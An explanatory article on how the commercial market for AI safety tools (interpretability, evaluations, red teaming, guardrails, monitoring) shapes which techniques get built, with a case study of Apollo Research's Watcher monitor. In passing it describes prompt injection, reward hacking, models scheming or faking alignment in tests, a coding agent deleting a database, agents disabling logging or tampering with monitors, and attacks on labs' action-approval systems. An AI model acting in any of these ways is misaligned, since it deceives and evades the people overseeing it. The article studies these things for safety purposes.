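# How the market for AI safety tools shapes which safety techniques get built

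## What AI safety tools are and who sells them

AI safety tools are products and services that inspect, test, filter, monitor or correct AI systems to prevent harm. The harm can be as small as a shop's chatbot giving one customer's address to another, or as serious as a far more capable model deceiving the engineers who are supposed to oversee it. Most of the techniques behind these tools came from researchers at universities, non-profits and frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Some of those researchers have since founded companies, and start-ups now sell safety tools to the labs, to ordinary businesses and occasionally to governments.

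What a tool can do depends heavily on how much of the model it can access. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn incoming text into outgoing text. Most businesses never see the weights of the AI they use. They send text to a lab's servers through an API (a connection between one company's software and another's) and get text back. A tool that only reads and writes text will work on nearly any model, but one that reads the model's internal activity needs the weights, which labs don't share for closed models. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can inspect these "open" models.

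### Five kinds of product

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to explain or change what it does. An interpretability tool analyses a model's weights and its activations, the numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output, to identify which internal patterns go with which behaviour. Some tools can also strengthen or suppress a pattern. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, sells a platform of this kind called Silico. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers it to teams that train or fine-tune models, who can use it, for instance, to find out whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on an accident of the training data. The company also promises a better model, writing that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable." This is an example of capability spillover, in which work on safety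 also makes AI more capable or more profitable to develop.

Most buyers of a tool like Silico are organisations with their own model. Silico can examine open models but has only limited access to closed ones such as ChatGPT or Gemini, according to AI-Radar's *Unveiling the LLM 'Black Box'*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives a price of $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers and adds that projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily reach seven figures.

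An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester supplies tasks and a scoring rule, runs the model on the tasks, and gets scores and transcripts. Being able to send the model text and read its replies is enough for this, though a tester looking for dangerous abilities wants more access than an ordinary customer gets. When the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI also supplied the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

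Labs want outside testing partly to support their own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A business usually just wants to know whether its AI product got worse after somebody changed the prompt or swapped the model. Braintrust sells software that checks for this, and New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), an article on a market-research blog, ranks it first among companies selling to such businesses.

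Red teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures. Unlike in an ordinary evaluation, the attacker tries something new whenever an attack fails. Red teamers send the system many hostile inputs and list the ones that worked. A common type of attack is prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. Text access is enough for red teaming, but attacking a model before its release also requires the lab's cooperation.

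Gray Swan, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, sells red teaming to labs and businesses. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 people compete to break AI models in the company's Arena and have generated over a million records of attacks. Gray Swan trains two products on those records: Shade, an AI agent that automatically attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a guardrail.

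A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs and blocks some of them. The customer writes a policy, such as no card numbers in replies, and the guardrail checks each message against it. The guardrail sits outside the model, so it needs only text. The typical buyer is a business that provides an AI product to its customers or staff. Somebody is usually waiting for the reply, so the check has to be fast and cheap, which rules out slow, thorough methods that an evaluator could run overnight. False alarms are also a problem because each one interrupts a legitimate user.

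Runtime monitoring tools analyze logs of conversations and agents' actions while an AI system is in use. They alert people when something looks wrong and keep a record for auditors. A monitor that can also stop an action is a guardrail, and many companies sell the two together. WitnessAI, for example, sells to businesses that worry about what employees and AI agents do with company data.

Most monitoring analyzes text, but some uses a probe, a small classifier that detects a property in the model's internal activity, such as whether the model is handling private data. To build one, researchers run the model on examples with and without the property, record the internal activity (the activations) and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the property is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating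 instead of doing the task. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. But only a lab, or a company that hosts an open model itself, has access to them.

### Three kinds of buyer

Frontier labs own their models' weights and employ their own safety researchers, so they have most reason to buy what they can't easily make in-house, such as a large crowd of outside attackers or a test result that people will believe because somebody else produced it. Link counts 11 recent system cards, the reports that labs publish alongside new models, that cite Gray Swan's work. But there are very few of these labs, so a seller that depends on them has high customer concentration, meaning that much of its revenue comes from a few buyers. The extreme case is monopsony, a market with a single buyer, who can therefore push down the price.

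Far more businesses use AI than develop it, and the safety tools they can buy depend on their access to the models. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses and helps people found safety companies, suggests interpretability tools and evaluation infrastructure for those with direct access to frontier models. For companies that build applications on those models, it suggests content screening, red teaming and monitoring for misuse. Enterprises and governments that automate their own work get guardrails, observability platforms and software that detects made-up answers.

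One seller can serve both labs and businesses, as Gray Swan does with its 20-odd customers. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, which explains why the venture capital firm invested in Gray Swan, describes how the lab work supports the business work. Attackers find weaknesses in the labs' newest models, Gray Swan's Shade replays the same attacks against enterprise systems, and its Cygnal blocks them there. If this works as Madrona describes, a lab contract is worth more to Gray Swan than the fee, because it supplies attacks that the company can use in a product with a much larger market.

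Governments are so far more visible as partners than as customers. A 2025 red-teaming challenge on Gray Swan's Arena carried the name of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the institute's American counterpart joined as a co-judge. New Market Pitch mentions that the non-profit research lab Transluce has worked as a contractor to the EU's AI Office.

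All of these buyers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. If a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale of the model or any safety tool. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. BlueDot concedes the problem ("Markets are terrible at pricing safety") but still argues for founding companies, because it believes the alternatives lack the money, user feedback and distribution to get safety techniques into wide use.

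### Four sources of money

A company that makes safety tools can support itself through sales, but few disclose their sales figures. Madrona writes that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters. Without a starting figure, it is hard to tell how large that revenue is. It could have grown from $200,000 to over $2 million or from $5 million to over $50 million.

Most young companies in the field therefore also raise venture capital. A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, usually for about ten years, and buys shares in start-ups. Most of those shares end up worth little, so a few successes have to cover the losses and provide the profit. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and aims to triple its $200 million. Ten of the companies fail, and eight return only the $80 million the fund put into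 them. The last two must bring in the remaining $520 million. If the fund owns 15% of each, each has to be worth about $1.7 billion.

The fund can't rely on slow profits, because its own investors want cash back within the decade. It needs an exit, usually a sale of the company or a stock listing, which lets founders and investors get their money out. A safety company that earned a steady $5 million a year might do a lot of good but would still disappoint the fund. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* shows the kind of exit investors hope for. The start-up was Goodfire, and the sum was at least four times its valuation in February 2026.

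The table gives recent funding for each kind of product. The figures for Goodfire and Gray Swan come from the companies' own announcements (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* is the first of them), and the figure for Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for evaluation and red teaming, comes from a news report, SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025). The rest come from New Market Pitch and are less reliable. They include the yearly totals for guardrails, from New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*

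| Product | Recent venture funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Goodfire, $150 million (February 2026) | Goodfire |
| Evaluations | Promptfoo, $18.4 million (July 2025) | SiliconANGLE |
| Evaluations | LMArena, $150 million (January 2026); Braintrust, $80 million (February 2026) | New Market Pitch |
| Red teaming | Gray Swan, $40 million (May 2026), which also pays for its guardrail | Link |
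| Guardrails | Stand-alone companies: $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025, none in January–May 2026 | New Market Pitch |
| Runtime monitoring | WitnessAI, $58 million (January 2026) | New Market Pitch |

The blog New Market Pitch counted about $369 million in funding for the whole field in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. These totals are rough. The 2026 figure omits Braintrust's round and the one Gray Swan announced on May 28, although the blog lists both companies among the top AI safety start-ups. Adding them would bring the total to about $559 million. The figure also includes $150 million for LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer and can only loosely be called a safety tool. Even so, funding has probably grown since 2024, and it is probably concentrated in a few companies, since three received 81.5% of the money in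 the 2026 count. Larger computer-security firms bought several guardrail companies in 2025, so the disappearance of such companies doesn't mean that demand ended.

Philanthropic funding is smaller and comes from fewer funders. BlueDot notes that the AI start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. Safety tools get little venture money, however. BlueDot puts venture investment in AI at roughly $190 billion in 2025, and New Market Pitch's total for safety companies that year is about a third of one percent of that. Governments fund their own institutes and some outside research, for example through the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant programme.

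### Tools from outside the market

Many safety tools are developed outside this market. Transluce makes Docent, which helps researchers analyse what AI agents did over long transcripts. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free and open-source framework for building and running evaluations, and also designs its own tests. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one set, which simulates a model working inside an AI company to see whether it would undermine the safety research it is helping with. The frontier labs also have their own interpretability teams.

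Companies and non-profits sometimes do the same job. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would carry out embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI developer with access to non-public systems. METR and Transluce are non-profits. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a public purpose named in its charter. The fourth, Apollo Research, said in January 2026 that it was becoming one. Transluce is doing its six-week pilot without pay, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

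A technique can get built without paying customers, but one that has them can draw on far more money. A guardrail that catches card numbers in a chatbot's replies has thousands of potential buyers, while a method for catching a model that deceives its developers has perhaps a handful. Most of the people that method would protect will never buy it. Which of the techniques that researchers could develop does this market select, and how?

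## How customers' willingness to pay selects techniques

A company that depends on sales will develop a safety technique if the number of buyers multiplied by the price each will pay exceeds the cost of building, selling and supporting the tool. Venture capital lets a start-up operate for a few years without meeting this condition, but only because its investors expect it to do so eventually.

A buyer that only wants to protect itself won't pay more for a safety tool than the loss it expects the tool to prevent, which is the reduction in the probability of a failure times what the failure would cost the buyer. Harm to others raises that limit only if a court, a regulator or an insurer makes the buyer pay for it.

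### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells a filter that stops chatbots from leaking customers' data. Each of 2,000 firms pays $50,000 a year for the filter and saves $200,000 a year by using it, so each comes out $150,000 ahead. The seller's revenue is 2,000 × $50,000 = $100 million a year.

Suppose a technique would make a frontier lab's newest model less likely to cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, cutting the yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. To society, this is worth $10 trillion × 0.0001 = $1 billion a year. But the lab is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so to the lab the technique is worth at most $500 billion × 0.0001 = $50 million a year, which is 5% of its value to society.

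If each tool costs $60 million a year to develop and support, the leak filter makes a profit of $40 million and the catastrophe tool loses at least $10 million. A company will therefore build the leak filter, although its total benefit of $400 million a year is less than half of the catastrophe tool's.

The $50 million figure is also optimistic, because buyers rarely pay the full value of what they get. The firms in the example pay a quarter of what the filter saves them, and a lab that bargained equally well would pay $12.5 million. Even four such labs, each with its own model and its own risk to reduce, would together pay only $50 million.

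### How much the externality matters

Because a lab's losses are limited, some of the damage its models could do is an externality. The AI policy writer Dean Ball imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Since Anthropic is worth only about $800 billion, Ball concludes that it has "little incentive" to prevent such an event at real cost to itself. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes this and replies that the incentive is too small but far from zero. Baker assumes that an $800 billion company is bankrupt once claims reach $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company.

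Baker then adds diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the numbers imply that every $20 million of safety spending cuts the risk tenfold. The company would choose to spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. So a gap of more than twelve to one in motive shrinks to less than three to one in spending, because the first few million dollars do most of the good. The remaining gap still matters a lot. At the company's preferred level of spending, society faces an expected loss of about $109 million, compared with $8.7 million at society's preferred level. (Baker's own figure is $122 million, which seems to include the company's $13.3 million of spending.)

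If real techniques have roughly this pattern of returns, labs will pay for cheap techniques that remove most of the risk, and the expensive ones that address the remaining risk won't have a buyer.

Besides their own expected losses, labs respond to pressure from staff who threaten to quit, governments that write rules and a public that complains. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers how this pressure affects the choice of safety measures. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its developers.) A developer that shares safety researchers' concerns, or bargains directly with people who do, will implement whatever reduces risk most for a given cost, whereas a developer under pressure from people with other beliefs will implement whatever satisfies them most cheaply, some of which may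 be "safety theater". Outside pressure can therefore raise what a lab will pay above the ceiling in the example, but the extra money goes to techniques that outsiders can understand and verify.

### Which techniques sell

Tools sell better when they deal with frequent, visible failures. A firm whose chatbot leaks data ten times a year, at $20,000 a time, has the same expected loss of $200,000 a year as a firm that faces a $200 million disaster once in a thousand years. But the first firm can count the leaks in its incident reports, and if a filter stops nine of the ten, it will see the drop in next year's reports. No firm can observe the thousand-year disaster often enough to estimate its probability or tell whether a tool has lowered it. The buyer has to take the seller's word that the tool works, and most buyers will pay less for a tool they can't check.

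Customers' willingness to pay also favors techniques that show results quickly. Business customers commonly try software for a few weeks or months before they sign a contract, then decide about a year later whether to renew. They can see the value of a monitor that catches an agent deleting the wrong files during the trial, but by the renewal date they will have seen no benefit from a technique that will matter when models are much more capable.

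A tool that works without the model's weights has thousands of potential buyers. If a tool needs the weights, as a probe does, that number falls to perhaps dozens, and each buyer has to pay much more to cover the same cost.

A vendor's costs stay lower when its customers have similar needs. If 2,000 customers all use the same few coding agents, the vendor can write one product and sell it to all of them. Costs rise with sales when every customer needs a custom evaluation. Such a business can be a good consultancy, but it won't grow fast enough for a venture fund.

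### Research without a commercial buyer

Much safety research doesn't meet these conditions. A proof that some training method is safe has no obvious customer, since anyone can use it once it is public. The limited losses in Baker's model reduce demand for research on rare catastrophes. And methods for future models would solve problems that nobody has yet.

Supporters of commercial safety work largely agree. In *The case for AGI safety products* (January 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety company Apollo Research, argues in detail for selling safety tools. But Hobbhahn also writes that market feedback is actively harmful for almost all theoretical work, because it forces an organisation to switch to something with a clearer business case. Hobbhahn would also leave most governance research to non-profits or small teams that don't have to make a profit. Geoff Ralston,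 whose Safe AI Fund invests in safety start-ups, similarly writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some challenges demand public investment and sustained research into alignment and governance.

The largest new organisation for such research is Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team at UK AISI and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI safety. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants reasons to be confident that the AI will behave well. One example is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Theorists have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions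 and then make real training fit those assumptions more closely. It says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work, which is reasonable for a research portfolio but would make the work very hard to sell.

Philanthropy is paying for research that has no customers. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder for now. The grant is slightly bigger than Goodfire's $150 million venture round, so research without customers can be well funded, but it depends on very few donors. The next donors' money may also come from AI, since Resolution hopes for an "enormous influx" of philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock listing.

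Governments and labs also fund some of this research. UK AISI has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and chosen a first group of 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the topics include computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and a typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and says it has no influence over the selection. So a lab will sometimes donate to research it wouldn't buy, though £5.6 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

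Labs could also do this research themselves, but Resolution argues that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Researchers who join a lab to work on something else get drawn towards its urgent problems. If that is right, a lab's internal budget has some of the same biases as the market.

### Hobbhahn's case for selling safety tools

Hobbhahn argues that by solving problems many customers have, companies can learn to solve the dangerous problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which few customers will pay to solve. Hobbhahn uses AGI to mean AI that can automate safety research, for instance by competently running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An "AGI safety product" is a profitable product that makes such systems meaningfully safer. Hobbhahn thinks evaluations, red teaming, interpretability,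 agent monitoring and computer security could all produce such products.

This works only if today's tools remain useful for later models. Hobbhahn expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, with large models trained on longer and longer tasks. If so, software for running evaluations should carry over, or at least take less time to adapt than a new tool would take to write. Monitors may carry over even if a model's chain of thought becomes unreadable, because the code and commands an agent sends to other systems will probably stay readable for longer.

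Lessons from ordinary problems also have to help with dangerous ones. A typical customer wants its AI not to leak private information. An AI developer should also want to know that a model it uses internally isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to share its developer's. Hobbhahn admits that these problems are mostly separate, but sees two kinds of overlap. Sometimes the obstacle is the lack of a good method, and a method developed for one problem can be reused for the other. For example, a well-calibrated monitoring system that finds leaks can be adapted to look for scheming. In other cases, the same solution works for both kinds of problem. Access controls that stop a malicious employee would also restrict a misaligned AI.

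Hobbhahn believes the overlap has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to see "baby versions" of failures theorists had predicted, such as models that pretend to be aligned. Ordinary customers sometimes run into these failures too, as when a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database. In terms of the demand model, once-hypothetical failures are becoming frequent and visible enough for companies to sell protection against them.

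Having customers makes safety work faster. Running a monitor in thousands of real coding sessions reveals far more failures than a research team could invent, and its makers soon find out whether a fix works. Hobbhahn also thinks automated safety research could make good use of $10–100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that venture capital is on average quicker to provide such sums than philanthropy. But one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirm Resolution's grant.

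Hobbhahn argues against leaving AI safety tools to companies that only want to make money. He says they would wait for obvious demand and so arrive too late, because some failures must be prevented the first time. He also says they would struggle to hire the few people who understand the risks.

The case for safety products holds if and only if making a product better for customers also makes advanced AI meaningfully safer. Hobbhahn calls products that fail this condition "actively bad", because they pull capable people towards less useful work. Anyone who thinks AGI safety mainly requires theoretical breakthroughs should reject the case outright.

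Suppose, using invented figures, that the leak-filter company spends $20 million of its $100 million revenue on research, and that its researchers could otherwise have raised $5 million in grants to work on catastrophic failures directly. If research done for customers is otherwise just as productive, the company does more good than the grants would only if over a quarter of its research carries over to catastrophic failures. That threshold would be lower if customer work gave researchers faster feedback, and higher if it led them to choose worse problems.

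Evidence from 2026 makes it less certain that enough of the work on today's monitors will carry over to later models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) warns that tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes evaluations of current models only the second priority of the company's scheming research, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Current monitors could still be useful for later models, but this evidence suggests that a vendor can't assume that improving its product for today's customers will be enough to make it work on those models.

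### Two objections

A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay who was also thinking of building safety monitors worried that they might be reliability products, without which businesses might use less AI because they couldn't trust it. The commenter suggested asking whether a lab that cared about safety only as far as it helped profits would build the product anyway. If so, the product probably adds little safety and may increase demand for AI.

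Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors could make commercial AI more useful but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since labs have hundreds of people working on that full-time. The commenter answered that more useful AI also makes developing models more profitable, a point Hobbhahn's reply doesn't really address. Another commenter saw this as an advantage because it gives companies a reason to invest in alignment. Whether safety tools speed up AI development overall is a separate, large question, but the commenter's test is useful for judging a single feature. A lab that cares only about profit would readily build a monitor that catches deleted files, but would have less reason to build one that catches a model quietly disabling its own oversight.

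The other objection is that companies drift towards whatever sells, which Hobbhahn calls "getting pulled sideways". In Hobbhahn's examples, a company that sells safety evaluations to labs may find that they pay more for capability evaluations and training environments. One that builds safety monitors may find that using them to analyse what models can do is a better business. One that starts by serving labs may find too few of them and turn to enterprise customers, without a clear argument that the new work helps with advanced AI. At each step the founders can tell themselves that the extra revenue will pay for more safety work later. Hobbhahn admits to being at risk of this motivated reasoning too.

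One reader of the essay thought founders should welcome the drift away from their original product, because many successful start-ups end up selling something else. On this view, a safety company should first find any product people want, and return to the safety product once it has plenty of money and staff.

A seller's size doesn't change the most a customer will pay. In the invented example, the lab will pay at most $50 million for the catastrophe tool whether the seller has ten employees or a thousand. A large company could develop the tool at a loss and cover that with its other profits, but its investors would have to agree, and by then most of its staff would have joined to work on something else. The reader's plan is possible for founders who keep control, but it depends on them still intending to build the tool, because they would have no commercial reason to return to it.

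### Apollo Research and Watcher

Apollo has applied Hobbhahn's argument to itself. It began in 2023 as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a smaller group's money and legal matters. Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation that also did interpretability research and had a small governance team. It became known for tests that showed frontier models scheming when researchers gave them a goal and strongly urged them to pursue it.

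On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It wrote that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard for a non-profit to meet. The new company paid the non-profit for its intellectual property at a price that an outside firm had assessed. The venture firm 50Y led a seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment). Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Ralston's fund also took part, and investors offered more money than Apollo accepted. The announcement didn't include the amount raised.

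Apollo set up a separate product team and reserved some board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of profit. Philanthropy still pays for some of its governance work and research. This fits the demand model well, since investors fund the work Apollo can sell and donors help fund the rest.

Apollo Research's Watcher monitors AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents read files, run commands and change software with the permissions of the engineer who started them. Apollo's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher in February, announced a partnership with the networking company Tailscale, and invited other companies to help develop the product. Apollo has since released a free version that users can install themselves.

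Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how the real-time version works. Simple rules approve or block about 55% of the agent's actions, for example by letting it read files. A cheap language model checks the rest and passes anything suspicious, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for the final decision. The stronger model rates each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation), and the customer chooses how high a rating triggers a block.

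In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 93% of high-severity failures and blocked no harmless actions. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo made the test cases by planting failures in recordings of real coding sessions. A planted failure is probably easier to spot than one from a capable model that is trying not to get caught, so the 93% is better evidence of how Watcher handles everyday failures than of how it handles scheming.

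Watcher has every feature that the demand model predicts customers will pay for. It reads text and needs no access to weights, so it can work with agents from several labs. Its customers all have much the same problem. The failures are also common. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* warns that an agent takes hundreds of actions a minute, and that "1% of the time" this leads it to expose a password or wreck a project.

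Apollo Research's Watcher is partly a reliability product, with some features that address AGI safety. Most of the 13 kinds of failure on Watcher Live's list are ordinary security problems, such as leaked data, deleted files and unapproved software. A few are closer to what safety researchers fear, such as "oversight subversion", where an agent turns off logging or tampers with its monitor. Apollo also has Watcher check whether an action shows that the user's intentions no longer guide the agent, even if it has done no damage yet. Most failures today delete or expose something, but Apollo expects loss of control over the agent to become the main problem as agents work for longer on their own. A vendor interested only in current sales would have less reason to prepare for that.

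Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes a longer-term plan that starts with single coding agents and extends to teams of agents, then to whole companies of them, where badly designed incentives could teach agents to hide their failures. Watcher currently covers the start of this plan.

### Watcher's uptake and Apollo's research since

The public evidence on uptake is thin, and all of it comes from Apollo Research. Its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says that Watcher monitors "trillions of agent tokens a month" for fast-growing companies that build agents and for multinationals. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In a hiring post, Apollo writes that "many organizations" have deployed Watcher and that more are getting in touch. Neither statement includes revenue, customers' names or the number of paying customers.

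Trillions of tokens can come from a fairly small number of engineers, because coding agents repeatedly reread long files and conversations. If one busy engineer's agents use a billion tokens a month, which is only an assumption, then a trillion tokens is a month's use by a thousand engineers. Watcher also has a free version, so its usage shows that people want the tool but not what they would pay for it. Hobbhahn wrote in January that the broad demand for safety monitoring had "not yet been verified in practice". Watcher's usage supports the prediction of broad demand but can't confirm it without sales figures.

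Apollo's published research has changed, though not in the way the drift objection predicts. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists six publications on scheming and related evaluations from 2025 and four from January to October 2026. Apollo at first continued its outside testing for labs. The same page lists seven assessments of new models or model families in 2025 and six in 2026, the latest from July. For one of those six, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

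The research on scheming has also become more fundamental. Apollo now mainly studies whether and how scheming will emerge in future systems, for example whether training on longer tasks makes models more deceptive. It published this agenda the day before it announced the conversion. Such work would be hard to sell, so this is a move away from the market. Interpretability, a major part of Apollo's work in 2024, doesn't appear in the May 2026 update, but no evidence connects its absence to the conversion.

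The clearest addition is monitoring. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists a May 2026 research agenda on how to spend $10–100 million on extremely good monitors for coding agents. In July, Apollo compared 16 language models as monitors, published advice on how to instruct them, and described its attacks on the system that decides which of Claude Code's actions to allow. In September, it tested OpenAI's equivalent in the same way and found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposes how outsiders working inside a lab could check whether its monitors would catch a rogue AI.

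This is at least part of the transfer that Hobbhahn hoped for. Apollo builds monitors for ordinary companies and publishes work that labs can use to improve the monitors they use on their own, more capable agents. Apollo would probably have done some of this research without a product to sell, but its choice to monitor coding agents matches what customers want now.

Apollo also shows small signs of being pulled towards the market. In January it wrote about building "AGI safety products", while Apollo Research's *About Apollo* now describes "an AI security tool". The same page lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under monitoring and product. Both are weak evidence, since any sensible company describes its product in words that buyers know. Better evidence would be how Apollo divides its staff and computing budget between research and Watcher, and which Watcher features it keeps improving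 if customers ask only for protection against leaks and deletions.

Watcher's customers may not know what protection is worth to them. Apollo Research admits that the cost of any particular bad action by an agent is hard to estimate, which makes it hard for security buyers to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Apollo is working on better estimates.

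## Why buyers struggle to judge safety tools, and what computer security shows

A buyer who knows what protection is worth still has to find out whether a particular tool provides it. Vendors usually know much more about this than their customers. Economists have studied such gaps in knowledge since 1970, when George Akerlof showed that they can shrink or even destroy a market.

### The market for lemons

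The main example in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

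In Akerlof's mathematical version, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on sale is then p/2, and a car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p for a car worth 0.75p to them on average, so no cars sell at any price.

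Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good guardrail costs its vendor $70,000 a year per customer and saves the customer $100,000, while a poor one costs $10,000 and saves $20,000. If half of the guardrails on sale are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average saving of $60,000. Vendors of good guardrails would lose at least $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market, and buyers then pay at most $20,000. Vendors of good guardrails could stay only if at least 62.5% of the guardrails on sale were good, because the average saving would then be at least $70,000.

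Car owners learn how good their car is by driving it, but a company that sees no incidents for a year can't tell whether its guardrail worked or nobody made a serious attack. Vendors are also unsure how well their product works, because they can't test it against future attacks. Akerlof's model suggests that this shared ignorance harms trade less than if only vendors knew the quality, because when buyers and sellers have the same beliefs about quality, sales continue at a price that reflects the expected quality. But a vendor still has little reason to spend money on an improvement it can't demonstrate.

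### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used Akerlof's model in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. He also argued that security fails when the people who could protect a system aren't the ones who suffer if it breaks.

The main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that liability affects which security measures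 a company buys as well as how much it spends.

In Anderson's second example, from the economist Hal Varian, attackers take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect the machine, but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. Similarly, a business that buys a guardrail has little reason to pay to stop its chatbot from helping a user defraud a stranger.

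### How a guardrail decides, and why false alarms dominate

Most guardrails contain a classifier, a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It gives each request a score, such as from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hostile), and the guardrail blocks requests that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Each check also takes time. If an AI agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and the guardrail checks each one, a 0.2-second check adds 40 seconds in total, and a one-second check adds more than three minutes.

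Suppose a company's AI product receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its guardrail catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 alarms are real, even though the guardrail classifies 99% of all requests correctly. The cause is the low base rate, which is the small share of requests that are hostile.

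Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the tool caught 99% of attacks, 0.98% of its alarms would be real. If the vendor instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the share would rise to 8.7%.

The customer's costs have the same effect. Suppose a false alarm costs the company $2 in lost business and support, and a missed attack costs it $100 on average. Suppose also that a higher threshold would cut false alarms to 0.1% but reduce detection from 95% to 75%.

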